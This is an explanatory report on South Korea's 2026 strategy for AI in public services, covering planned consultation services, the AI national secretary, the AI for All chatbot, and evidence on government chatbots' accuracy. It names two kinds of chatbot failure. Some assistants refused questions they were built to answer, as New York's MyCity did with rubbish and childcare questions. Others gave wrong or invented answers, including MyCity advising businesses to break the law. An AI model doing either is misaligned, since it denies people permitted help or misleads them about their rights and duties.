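# South Korea's "AI democratic government" strategy for public services

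## What is South Korea's AI government strategy and where did it come from?

The AI democratic government strategy is South Korea's plan for using artificial intelligence in public services, policy-making and officials' everyday work. Its full Korean title translates as "strategy for realising the world's best AI democratic government". The Interior Ministry (formally the Ministry of the Interior and Safety, 행정안전부), which runs the country's digital government, wrote the strategy. Its minister, Yun Ho-jung, reported it to the Cabinet on 25 August 2026, at a meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. By that date, ministers had been using the phrase "AI democratic government" for a year, and several of the strategy's projects were already running.

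### What the minister reported

Yun set out three aims: a government that is kind to the people, works with them, and is competent for them. In the HuffPost Korea article *'메가 프로젝트' '모두의 AI' 이어 'AI 민주정부'도 등장*, 김 (2026) traces these aims to the phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people" in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address.

The commitments are more practical than the aims. The ministry will set up AI consultation, systems that answer citizens' questions about public services by text or voice, at all hours, in welfare, safety, tax, agriculture, and food and drugs. These are due to start in 2027, according to 강 (2026), in *내년부터 세금·돌봄도 AI 상담…‘AI 정부’ 뭐가 달라지나 [강 기자의 세종실록]*, an explainer in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. An AI national secretary, an assistant that gathers scattered public services in one place and guides each user through them, is planned for the same year.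 People now look for a service and apply for it, but the ministry wants the state to find the service that fits them and contact them first, according to 박 (2026), in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*, a report carried by the broadcaster KNN. Disaster information will move to a single service called 국민안전24 (roughly, National Safety 24), in 22 languages. The ministry also wants to supply AI care devices to older people and to forecast how wildfires spread.

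Square for Everyone, a planned platform for the second aim, would use AI to sort and summarise citizens' policy proposals and compare them with existing policies.

The rest concerns the civil service. On-AI, a work-management system that helps officials check laws and draft reports, should reach 47 central agencies by the end of 2026. An AI Government Lab will let officials build their own AI tools and share them with other ministries and local governments. Every official will get basic AI training, and the ministry will train 20,000 of them as specialists. The ministry will also introduce ethics standards for public-sector AI and an AI impact assessment to address risks to privacy, security and ethics. The assessment is a structured review of how a system may affect people's rights, safety and treatment.

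### Electronic government before AI

The ministry is adding all this to a government that went online long ago. The *Executive summary* of a review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies, calls Korea a global leader in digital government and credits decades of investment and institutional reform. The OECD prepared the review with the Interior Ministry, which may have made the praise more generous. According to the OECD's *Assessment and recommendations*, the Interior Ministry steers digital transformation inside the government and coordinates the work across the public sector, alongside cross-government committees and supporting agencies.

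What most Koreans see of this is Government24, the state's main website and app for certificates, applications and benefits. It has siblings. Other parts of the state built their own portals, many with "24" in the name, and a citizen has to know which one handles the matter in hand. Kim Hyung-chul, who heads the National Information Society Agency (the state body that supports digital government), made this his main complaint in an interview two weeks before the Cabinet meeting. In 장 (2026), in *'NIA 수장' 김형철 "AI 정부 하나로 연결…'OO24' 찾아다니는 시대 끝낼 것*, Kim wants people to stop going from one "24" site to the next and to reach every service through a single AI. The AI national secretary is the strategy's answer to that complaint. (The strategy also puts all disaster information on a site whose name ends in 24.)

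Korea has plenty of online services, but people have trouble finding the right one or knowing that it exists, which is an unusual problem for a government. An assistant that can interpret a question in plain language and route it to the right system is a reasonable response, provided the systems behind it can exchange data.

Some AI services were in place before August 2026. 행정안전부 (2026), the Interior Ministry's work report for the year, records that a conversational version of Government24 covering 10,080 kinds of application had opened, along with a service already called AI national secretary. The ministry counted 89.8% of reactions to AI national secretary as positive but didn't say how many people reacted or what they were asked. The 2027 version therefore expands something people can already use.

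### Two ministries and a committee

The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry), not the Interior Ministry, leads AI policy as a whole. It is responsible for research, computing infrastructure, AI companies and training. It also leads AI for All, a free AI service for the general public. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that the service will open on 15 December 2026 and will include a chatbot for help with government services, including tax. At the beginning of December, both ministries were therefore preparing assistants that citizens might ask the same tax questions.

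The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), launched in September 2025, sits above both. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) describes it as the top-level body for AI policy. It sets the national direction and coordinates the ministries. Each ministry sends a chief AI officer of vice-ministerial rank to a council chaired by the president's senior secretary for AI.

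### From national task to Cabinet report

Lee took office in June 2025, and Yun became interior minister in July. Financial News' *Mobilizing All Government Capabilities to Speed Up Disaster Recovery* (2025) lists "AI democratic government" among the priorities at the start of Yun's term, though the idea had little substance yet. A commentary that autumn, Asia Business Daily's *[Policy Pulse] Four Key Issues on the Path to an AI Government*, welcomed the idea and the experience Korea could draw on, but judged the institutional framework inadequate.

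On 13 August 2025 the new government published its programme for the presidential term, with five goals, 23 strategies and 123 national tasks. *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점*, by 정 of the Korea Institute of Public Administration, places 29 of the tasks under innovation and the economy, a group that includes AI, science and the energy transition. The AI tasks are numbered consecutively and divided between ministries. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, a survey of state AI programmes by Korea University professor 김 (2026), lists tasks 20 to 23 under the Science Ministry. They cover computing infrastructure, wide use of AI, advanced technology and talent, and an "AI basic society" in which everyone shares the benefits. Task 24, "realising the world's best AI democratic government", went to the Interior Ministry. Its wording is almost identical to the title of the strategy that Yun brought to the Cabinet a year later.

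Soon afterwards, on 2 September 2025, the ministry announced its 2026 budget proposal under the same slogan. The proposal included a new allocation for AI across the whole government, according to Asia Business Daily's *Interior Ministry Sets 2026 Budget at 76.44 Trillion Won* (2025).

The ministry's December 2025 government innovation strategy had two themes, full-scale adoption of AI and a larger role for citizens, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Innovation Strategy Announced*. The ministry planned a council of ministries and local governments to carry it out, alongside a committee of academics and practitioners. The August strategy kept both themes, with two of its three aims concerning the public and the third concerning public officials.

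The National AI Strategy Committee was meanwhile writing a plan for the whole country. According to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the AI Action Plan for 2026–2028, the drafting involved about a hundred meetings in three months and an overnight debate, and produced a first draft in November 2025. The plan covers twelve areas, including computing capacity, defence, culture and the use of AI in the public sector. According to Lee, in *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three*, the government took the plan to the Cabinet on 10 February 2026, and the Committee added detail and approved it at a meeting later that month. At that meeting the Committee also approved a paper on rebuilding the state's computer infrastructure, which it had written after a data-centre fire in September 2025 took 709 government systems offline.

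By the spring, the government was carrying out task 24 through 30 core tasks that it tracks across ministries, 12 starter projects in central and local government, and a support centre for public-sector AI that opened in April 2026, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 공공AI 박람회] 〈중〉 AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로*, published in the trade paper ETNews.

A draft of the strategy came up on 9 July 2026, at the first National Policy Coordination Meeting chaired by the new prime minister, Han Seong-sook. *'국민만을 위해' '따뜻한 포용 행정'…추상적 문구 난무한 국가정책조정회의* (정, 2026) criticizes the meeting for its mostly abstract phrases, while *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전…연말까지 47개 중앙기관에 '온-AI' 도입* (안, 2026) reports two firm promises, to introduce On-AI in 47 agencies and to release 100 core public datasets, both by the end of the year.

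Comparing the August report with the ministry's work report gives a rough idea of how much the August report added. The work report almost certainly predates the Cabinet meeting by a few weeks, since its figures run to 31 July 2026 and it lists August events as still to come.

| Commitment reported on 25 August 2026 | Position in the ministry's earlier work report |
| --- | --- |
| AI consultation in five fields, from 2027 | Not listed |
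| AI national secretary as a single window, from 2027 | A service of that name already open, with more functions planned |
| Square for Everyone | Listed as a plan |
| On-AI in 47 central agencies by December | Listed, with the same number and deadline |
| AI Government Lab | Listed as a plan |
| 20,000 AI specialists | Listed, with 2030 as the deadline and about 500 already trained |
| Ethics standards for public-sector AI | Draft finished, guidance on adoption already distributed |
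| AI impact assessment | Not listed |

On this comparison, only the five-field consultation service and the impact assessment may be new. Even they may not be, since the July draft could have included both, and their absence from a slide deck is weak evidence that nobody was working on them. The strategy mostly gathered existing projects under three headings and gave them the president's attention.

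### The standing of a Cabinet report

Under South Korea's constitution, the Cabinet, formally the State Council, deliberates on the executive's important policies, while statutes and the budget need a vote of the National Assembly. Yun, the minister, presented a policy statement in August to the president and the other ministers on what the Interior Ministry intended to do. The report carries political weight, particularly because the president chaired the meeting, and an official who ignores it may have to explain why. But it does not authorise spending or give citizens a right to an answer from an AI system, let alone a correct one.

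The AI Basic Act, the general law on AI in force since January 2026, places legal duties on organisations. Those duties apply whether or not ministers continue to pursue the strategy, which is only policy. The Action Plan is also mostly policy, but the Act requires the government to adopt a basic plan every three years, so the Action Plan has a second title, the AI basic plan for 2026–2028.

Eight days after the Cabinet meeting, the Interior Ministry announced a 2027 budget proposal that included 1.4696 trillion won for AI democratic government. 강 (2026), in *행안부, 내년 AI 민주정부에 1.47조 투입…클라우드 전환도 확대*, reports that this is 16.1% more than in the original 2026 budget, which implies a rise of about 200 billion won from about 1.27 trillion. The ministry's whole proposal comes to 84.7 trillion won, but 77.2 trillion of that is tax revenue it passes on to local governments. AI democratic government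 takes about a fifth of the remainder, a large enough share to suggest that the ministry is serious about it. The Assembly can still change the figure.

### Why "democratic"?

The ministry calls its plan for chatbots and report-drafting software "democratic" because, as Yun explained it according to 김 of HuffPost Korea, the strategy's purpose is popular sovereignty, and AI is a means of making the people the real masters of government. 최 (2026) likewise writes in *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화* that the government wants AI to do more than speed up administration.

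Lee's administration calls itself the "government of popular sovereignty" (국민주권정부), a name with a recent history. On 3 December 2024 the then president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The National Assembly voted it down within hours, with crowds outside the building, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Lee won the election that followed. His government was using the language of popular sovereignty about nearly everything, including AI. When the Interior Ministry presented its 2026 work plan in December 2025, "AI democratic government" appeared next to a "nation of the people". Asia Business Daily's *Government to Designate 'National Sovereignty Day'* reports that the same plan would make 3 December a day in honour of the citizens who protected the constitutional order.

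The most plausible argument connecting AI to sovereignty is that AI could handle more proposals and benefit cases than officials can. Officials can read only so many proposals from the public, and people don't claim benefits they don't know about. If AI can read every proposal and identify every unclaimed benefit, more people will receive support and have their views considered. Hwang Gyu-cheol, who heads the ministry's AI government office, described the ambition at a forum in Seoul in September 2026. In 강 (2026), in *[정보통신 미래모임] “행정 전면 AI로 재설계”…'AI 민주정부' 속도*, Hwang presents the move from digital government to AI government as a new model for reforming the state, with public participation redesigned along with services and office work.

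Among the August commitments, however, only Square for Everyone gives citizens a route into policy, and officials will still choose what to do with their proposals. A quick and accurate answer about a tax deduction is good service, but a government without elections could provide it too. A law on citizen participation would give the strategy a stronger claim to be called democratic. The ministry's work report lists among its tasks a basic act that would guarantee public deliberation and set up a committee for it, but the National Assembly would have to pass it.

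## What will the AI consultation services offer from 2027?

AI consultation in all five fields will start in 2027, according to reports of the August announcement, including the one by 강 of Seoul Shinmun. The reports do not specify a month.

The services' subjects are clearer than their timetable. 박 gives examples of what people will be able to ask, and the table lists them with the bodies that handle such questions today. It is an inference that these bodies will run the new services and that the ministry will build on their existing phone lines and websites.

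| Field | Announced subjects | Who handles them today | Existing line or website |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare | Care services | Ministry of Health and Welfare | 129 call centre; Bokjiro website |
| Safety | Weather warnings and hazards; probably symptoms and prevention of infectious diseases | Interior Ministry; Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency | National disaster safety portal; 1339 call centre |
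| Tax | Conditions for deductions, filing deadlines, tax relief | National Tax Service | 126 call centre; Hometax website |
| Agriculture | Pests and crop diseases, growing techniques, farm policy | Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Rural Affairs; Rural Development Administration | Nongsaro website |
| Food and drugs | Diet | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | 1577-1255 call centre; Food Safety Korea website |

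(박 mentions infectious diseases without assigning them to a field. Safety seems the best fit.)

The tax consultation, one of the service's five fields, probably predates the strategy. On 24 November 2025, nine months before the Cabinet report, the Science Ministry chose ten AI projects for everyday life, including an AI consultant on national taxes that would shorten the wait for advice. According to Asia Business Daily's *Leading the Application of AI Public Services for Citizens*, the government planned to finish the data and models for the ten projects by 2026 and expand the services nationwide from 2027. The tax consultation in the August strategy has the same purpose and start date, so it is probably the same project.

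Tax also suits this kind of system because the rules are in writing and questions surge around the year-end settlement for employees in January and the income tax returns in May. Published rules cover nearly everything on the announced list. They can establish a filing deadline, which is the same for everyone in the same position, but working out a refund requires the taxpayer's own records and a different sort of service.

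Farming questions are harder to answer because the right treatment depends on the crop, the weather and what the grower has already sprayed, and a message such as "yellow spots on my pepper leaves" gives little of this information. One of the ten projects of 2025 also concerned farm produce, but it was meant to help shoppers by comparing prices between regions, recommending where to buy and suggesting substitute ingredients. It is hardly a forerunner of a service that advises farmers.

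For food and drugs, 박's only clear example is information about diet, which is a low-risk place to start. The same ministry also handles questions about whether two medicines are safe together, and a wrong answer to one of those could put somebody in hospital.

Several projects to put AI into welfare call centres were under way by the spring. The Science Ministry invited other ministries to ask for help with AI, received 39 requests from 15 agencies, and picked ten in April 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Solving On-Site Challenges with AI* describes one of these, at the Danuri Call Center, which supports foreigners and multicultural families, including victims of violence. Danuri takes about 230,000 consultations a year in 13 languages and already operates around the clock. Its counsellors told visiting vice-ministers that AI could reduce their workload at night and on holidays, when staff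 are short, and help with complicated legal questions. Another of the ten projects is a government-wide AI hub for telephone consultation, under the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission. If the hub works, callers won't need to know which of the five fields their question belongs to.

### Disaster information and care devices

In safety, unlike the other fields, the system will sometimes send information before the user asks. The ministry wants National Safety 24, its planned single source of disaster information, to identify a user's situation and send the relevant weather warnings and hazard information. To do that, it would need at least the user's rough location.

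The plan to offer 22 languages is ambitious, since Danuri, a specialist service for foreigners, offers 13. Standing advice, such as what to do in an earthquake, is fairly easy to provide in many languages because a translator only has to check each version once. Live warnings, such as those about landslides, are harder because they have to go out within minutes, which leaves almost no time for a person to check the Vietnamese or Uzbek translation. The ministry has not announced how it will translate these warnings. One cautious approach would be to translate a fixed set in advance and let the software fill in only the place and time.

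The AI care devices for older people are the vaguest of these commitments. 김's HuffPost Korea article covers them in half a sentence, alongside wildfire forecasting. In South Korea, such a device is often a smart speaker or talking doll for someone who lives alone. It chats, reminds its owner to take medicine, and alerts a care worker or emergency service if something seems wrong. Such a speaker could also offer the consultation services to people who don't use websites, but this is a guess, as nothing in the announcement connects the two.

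### The AI national secretary

The five consultation services answer questions by subject. The AI national secretary is supposed to spare people from working out the subject at all. To build it, according to 박, the ministry will connect three existing services:

- Government24.
- The older national secretary (국민비서), which sends official notices and reminders to people's phones.
- The Benefits Notifier (혜택알리미), which tells people about benefits they may be entitled to.

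Two of these were already changing before August. Digital Today, a technology news site, reports that the ministry planned to replace Government24's long menus with AI Government24. Users would ask in everyday language, and the system would explain the procedure, list the documents and link to the application page. The ministry was connecting services from 325 organisations to it and planned a full launch in the fourth quarter of 2026, after a pilot. It also planned to extend the Benefits Notifier to about 7,500 kinds of benefit by 2026.

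A fourth project has much the same purpose. The ministry meant to finish a plan by the third quarter of 2026 for a platform on which AI would analyse a person's request, propose a solution and connect the right systems, so that the person could do everything in one place. The platform would start with Government24 and the state's petition site and later take in every ministry. Digital Today lists this platform and the AI national secretary as separate tasks. A citizen seems unlikely to need both, so the ministry will presumably have to merge them or explain the difference.

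People may not have to visit a government site. In October 2025 the ministry signed agreements with Naver, which runs the country's best-known search portal, and Kakao, whose messenger KakaoTalk is on nearly every Korean phone. The agreements prepare for people to use public services through AI agents in the companies' apps. These agents can carry out tasks in other systems as well as answer questions. The ministry also wants more people to carry a mobile ID, so that an app can confirm who is asking.

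The case for this is that people already have these apps open all day, while few open Government24 unless they need something. The drawback is that a question about debt relief or domestic violence then goes through a private company. An industry source in the Financial News report *전국민 무료 '모두의 AI' 내달 출시* (이, 2026) says the government has no common rule yet on how much access privately developed assistants may have to public data and administrative systems.

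### AI for All

Private companies are also building AI for All, under the Science Ministry. It will launch before any of the 2027 services and will probably be many people's first experience of an AI that handles government business.

The Science Ministry announced the project on 13 July 2026. According to Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, the original plan was for a free general chatbot with no usage limits and an agent to help people find and apply for public services, with a beta version in late September and a launch by the end of the year. On 28 August, three days after Yun's report to the Cabinet, the ministry chose three consortia, led by the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao. A closed beta began in October, slightly later than planned, and continued in November. The companies were doing their final reviews on 2 December,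 according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026), so the public could not yet use AI for All in early December.

Much of the project is industrial policy. About 23 million South Koreans use generative AI, but only about 2 million pay for it, according to Kim and Han (2026) in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*. The government worries that foreign companies could raise their prices or restrict the free versions on which the other 21 million depend. It therefore wants at least 80% of the platform's models to be Korean. In return, it lends the top-ranked of the three companies 256 graphics processors and the other two 128 each, and from 2027 it plans to help with running costs too. The companies must keep essential functions free even after the state's computing support ends, according to Bahk (2026) in *AI access is now basic right,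 presidential policy aide says*. They may charge for premium features.

The three services will differ. 이 describes what each company is preparing:

- SK Telecom will offer its assistant by phone call and text message as well as by app and web, and is working on a link to Government24 for certificates such as proof of resident registration.
- KT will connect its assistant to partners that include the portal Daum, the fashion shop Musinsa, the property site Zigbang and the educational broadcaster EBS.
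- Kakao will put its assistant in KakaoTalk and extend it from answering questions to searches, bookings and applications.

SK Telecom's phone service may matter most for public services, since it could reach people who are uneasy with apps.

Financial News commissioned a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 on what they wanted from AI for All. Guidance on government support and public services, including help with applications, came second at 38.6%, behind searching for information and getting answers at 68.5%.

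The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the Cabinet on 1 December that the AI for All chatbot, due to launch on 15 December, will help with tax and certificates and, as AsiaOne reports, will use people's location to offer relevant services. But Bae also said that the government would add its own AI services gradually and that the finished form might come at the end of 2027, according to 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시*. People therefore probably won't be able to claim benefits through AI for All in its first week.

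Bae put its performance at about 90% of that of paid foreign services. The gap may matter less than it seems for public services, because a weaker model with the right document will often do better than a stronger one without it. For example, no model can reliably give next year's income limits for a benefit unless someone supplies them.

At the same meeting, President Lee suggested that people who use the service more should get a "data dividend" as a reward for the usage records that help improve it. Those records would include questions about tax debts and family trouble, so the government would need to decide which records to reward people for sharing.

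Kim and Han report that AI for All will work with the Interior Ministry's national secretary service. People would use the chatbot to get certificates, book public facilities, receive scholarship suggestions, and find and apply for welfare benefits. The Science Ministry's companies will probably provide the conversation, and the Interior Ministry the government functions behind it. These roles may overlap from 2027, when the Science Ministry also wants to turn AI for All into personal assistants that help with money, learning and retirement planning, and the Interior Ministry introduces a personal assistant of its own. If the two draw on different copies of the rules, they could give a person different answers about the same tax deduction.

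### How an assistant of this kind answers

The ministry has described what users will see but has published much less about how the services will work. Such services usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first looks up official text and then has a language model (software that produces text by predicting what comes next) write an answer from it. The steps below assume that design.

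A mother going back to work in March might type at eleven at night, "Can I get help paying for someone to look after my baby at home?"

**Identifying the request.** The model has to work out what she is asking for. She may mean the state's child-minding service, which sends carers to families' homes and subsidises the fee according to household income. She may also be entitled to a cash benefit for parents, or the father might take leave. A good assistant asks a question or two, such as how old the baby is and whether both parents work.

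**Retrieving official text.** Beforehand, the operator has cut the official guidance into short passages and converted each one into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the mother's question in the same way and measures how closely the question q and each passage d point in the same direction:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means that the two have little in common. Comparing vectors helps here because the mother never used the official name of the child-minding service, so a search for her exact words might have missed it. But last year's income table has almost the same vector as this year's, so their scores are too close to separate them. The operator therefore has to label every passage with its dates and the area it covers, and filter out the ones that don't apply.

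To draft the reply, the system passes the question and the best few passages to the model and instructs it to answer only from those passages and cite the source of each point. The model then writes that a subsidy exists, explains what it depends on, lists the documents and gives the link. It can still misread a passage, but the mother can open the source and check.

**Passing on a hard case.** Some questions should go to a person. The operator might have the system hand over when no passage matches the question well, when two passages conflict, or when the user mentions violence, illness or a dispute with an office. If no staff are available, such as late at night, the system may only be able to arrange a call for the morning and pass on the conversation so that the user doesn't have to start again.

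The Interior Ministry plans to make more people available for difficult cases. Digital Today reports that the ministry will test "complaint managers" in 22 cities, counties and districts. Each will have two to five managers, covering subjects such as construction, business support, the environment and welfare, who will follow complicated cases from receipt to completion. The ministry has not announced that AI assistants will refer cases to these managers, but such referrals would make sense.

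### Informing, transacting and deciding

So far, the assistant has only given the mother information about the rules, and nothing in the state's records has changed. If she now says "apply for me", she is asking for a transaction, in which a system acts in her name. If the system determined whether she gets the subsidy, and how much, it would be making a decision about her rights.

For the transaction, the assistant must first verify her identity, perhaps with her mobile ID, and get her permission to act. It then retrieves her household and income details, if the agencies' systems allow it, and fills in the form. She should review and confirm the completed form before the assistant submits it. A mistake is more serious here than in a conversation, because a wrong figure in an application can delay the money or require her to repay it.

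Issuing a certificate is easy and requires no judgement, because the record already exists and the person has a right to a copy. This is probably why certificates appear so often in the plans for AI for All.

An official at the mother's local office still decides on the subsidy, checking the household's income and circumstances against the rules. The August commitments don't include letting AI decide such cases, and the law on automated decisions would apply if the government tried to do so.

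| Step in the mother's case | Status | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understands an everyday question | Announced | AI Government24, as described by Digital Today |
| Retrieves current official text | Inferred | The ministry is preparing standard data for language models |
| Lists documents and links to the form | Announced | AI Government24 |
| Hands a hard case to a person | Inferred | Common practice in call centres |
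| Fills in and submits the application | Announced in general terms | AI for All, as described by Kim and Han |
| Shows her the form to confirm | Inferred | Ordinary precaution |
| Decides on the subsidy | Not announced for AI | An official decides today |

An answer from the assistant can have the effect of a decision. If it tells the mother that her household probably earns too much, she may well close the app and hire a carer at full price. She then has no official refusal to appeal, and the office never learns that she asked. The operator could reduce this risk by having the assistant offer her the form anyway and tell her that only the office can turn her down. Similarly, people who receive no notice from the Benefits Notifier may assume they have nothing to claim.

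## How reliable are government AI assistants, and who answers for their mistakes?

South Korea's National Tax Service has already tried AI consultation on a large scale on its phone line. People rang the line 2.12 million times in May 2023, the month for filing income tax returns. Only 250 consultants were answering, so about one call in four got through. For the following May, the agency added an AI voice system that could talk to 1,000 callers at once and took over when every consultant was busy. The Asia Business Daily's *[Hot Policy] "AI Provides Tax Consultation"... Simultaneous Phone Support for 1,250 People* reports that the share of calls getting through rose from 26% to 98%, and that AI handled 74% of the month's 1.41 million consultations. Calls fell by 32% because people no longer had to keep redialling. The agency put the cost at about 400 million won, against at least 8 billion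 won for 1,000 more staff.

That system gave callers scripted answers. Staff picked 3,000 key questions from past consultations and attached an answer to each, and the software matched the caller's question to one of them. The agency had been preparing a generative system but chose scripts because, as its technical team leader explained, it is hard to trace why a generative system gave a wrong answer. A scripted answer can also be wrong, but the person who wrote it can find it. The Asia Business Daily's *National Tax Service Introduces 'AI Consultation'* reports that the line also works at night and on holidays, and that callers can still speak to a person.

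The 98% measures only whether calls got through, not how many answers were right, how many callers complained or how many asked for a person afterwards. The Asia Business Daily credits AI with 1.06 million of 1.42 million consultations, which leaves about 360,000 for the consultants. A year earlier, they would have handled about 550,000, or 26% of 2.12 million calls. By this rough estimate, about a third fewer callers spoke to a person in the year when almost everybody got through. The consultants may have spent longer on harder cases, which would be a sensible use of their time, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

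The tax service has since moved towards generative AI. *AI-powered Hometax chatbot* (2026), a note from the accounting network Crowe, describes an upgrade of the text chatbot on the agency's website from fixed scripts to a generative system, starting on 1 May 2026. Use of the chatbot for value-added tax and year-end adjustments had already risen from 43,027 users in April 2025 to 51,670 in 2026, while questions per user fell from 2.6 to 1.9, according to The Asia Business Daily. Users may have asked fewer questions because the first answer was good or because they gave up sooner.

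Financial News' *NTS Commissioner Im Gwang-hyeon* (2025) reports a plan to introduce generative AI consultation fully from 2028, a year after the strategy's 2027 start date for the tax service. The service may therefore be only partial at first.

### What tests abroad found

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using published guidance on GOV.UK, the government website that GDS runs. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version; in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard that GDS applies to published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits the improvement to its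 data scientists and better underlying models; the latest version uses Anthropic's Claude.

This is a strict test, and many of the answers that failed it were partly right. But the assistant answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gave, then about 79 of every 100 such questions received a fully accurate answer, 9 received a flawed one, and 12 received none.

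Users' opinions are a much weaker guide. GDS reports that 73% of people in a follow-up survey found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses it lists for the app pilot, so the sample was probably very small. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports similar ratings, with nearly 70% finding the answers useful and just under 65% satisfied, even though the team judged accuracy too low for a government site. Most people who ask about a rule don't already know it, so they can't easily tell when the answer is wrong. The Interior Ministry's count of positive reactions to the existing AI national secretary has the same weakness.

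GDS released the assistant to all users of its app in May 2026. By then, New York City was abandoning its own assistant, a chatbot for business owners that it had launched in September 2023 as part of the MyCity website. Reporters soon found the chatbot advising businesses to break the law, and The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes how the city left it running.

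The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined the city's chatbot. Users asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. In a sample of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it gave no answer to 23. When auditors asked it twice about getting rid of business waste, it first responded that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Changing the word order or writing "nyc" in lowercase could produce a different result.

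The city's technology office insisted that accuracy was above 95%, a rate based on a smaller count of recorded prompts. The auditors recalculated it using every question asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Even that range may be too high, because the office did not count answers with "room for improvement" as errors. Korean agencies could cause the same confusion if they publish accuracy rates without explaining which questions they counted.

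New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut down the city's AI chatbot, citing a cost of around half a million dollars. In late January 2026 his administration had no date for the shutdown, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

Both of these assistants looked up official text. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested language models answering on their own. The researchers used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to turn 2,781 GOV.UK pages into 22,066 questions with reference answers. They then tested eleven models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and four ChatGPT models (4o, 4.1, 5.2 and o3). The ChatGPT models got 500 questions each and most of the others got 7,355.

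The scoring breaks each answer into single claims and checks them against the facts in the reference answer. Precision, P, is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports. Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, with a ceiling of 1. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference contains 10 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, then precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and recall is 9/10, or 0.9. The score is about 0.82.

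When the models saw no sample answers, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, at 0.87, and Kimi K2 the lowest, at 0.75. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, which implies that its typical answer was nearly perfect but a minority were very poor, and a citizen who gets a poor answer has no way of knowing it.

These scores are not error rates, because a true statement counts against the model if the reference answer omits it. The judge was also Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was one of the eleven under test. AI companies have released stronger models since, and having a model look up current guidance should also improve accuracy. The benchmark is better evidence of how models behave when they don't know something than of how accurate a Korean service would be in 2027.

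### Four ways to be wrong

Rules change, and a model that relies on its training data may give last year's rules. Majithia and colleagues expect their benchmark's reference answers to go out of date almost as soon as they publish them, for the same reason. The five Korean services will have the most outdated text to filter out each January, when many benefit levels change.

The best-known fault of AI assistants is making up information. In its first experiment, GDS saw a few cases in which the system presented false details as fact. Links to the source make this easier to catch, at least for users who click them.

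An answer that applies a real rule to the wrong person is harder to catch. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, an essay by a consultancy, recounts a test of GOV.UK Chat by The Times. The newspaper asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The assistant reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when expected adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. The person might still have qualified, since exactly £100,000 is not over the limit, but the assistant neither mentioned the limit nor asked about other income. The same mistake could arise with South Korea's basic pension for older people. Its means test counts property as well as income, so an assistant that asks only about monthly income can quote the right threshold and still mislead a homeowner.

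An assistant should decline some questions, but in the same no-samples test, the eleven models declined between 0% and 1.4% of the time. They also gave too much information. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained on average nearly 17 more claims than the reference answers. The Open Data Institute, where Majithia works, wants public services to be open about uncertainty and to keep answers close to official sources.

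An operator can make an assistant more cautious, but it may then refuse questions it was built to answer, as MyCity did with questions about rubbish collection and childcare. Asking a clarifying question is often better, which is why GDS added such questions after its web pilot.

### What a 3% error rate would mean

The table applies three error rates to the tax consultations that AI handled in May 2024 and to a year of consultations at South Korea's Danuri Call Center. People handle Danuri's consultations today, so its column is hypothetical. The 10% rate is GOV.UK Chat's measured shortfall, and the other two rates are assumptions.

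| Share of answers that are wrong | Tax line, one month (1.06 million) | Danuri, one year (230,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,600 | 2,300 |
| 3% | 31,800 | 6,900 |
| 10% | 106,000 | 23,000 |

At a 3% error rate, the tax line would give about a thousand wrong answers a day during the filing season. But the year before, nearly 1.6 million calls hadn't got through, though many were the same people redialling. A service that answers a million questions and gets 3% wrong could easily leave the public better off.

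Human staff make mistakes too. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors at TIGTA, the US Treasury's tax watchdog, listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines. They concluded that about a quarter of the callers had not received good service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. This figure isn't directly comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 10%, because poor service isn't the same as a wrong answer, but it does make it odd to expect perfection from a chatbot.

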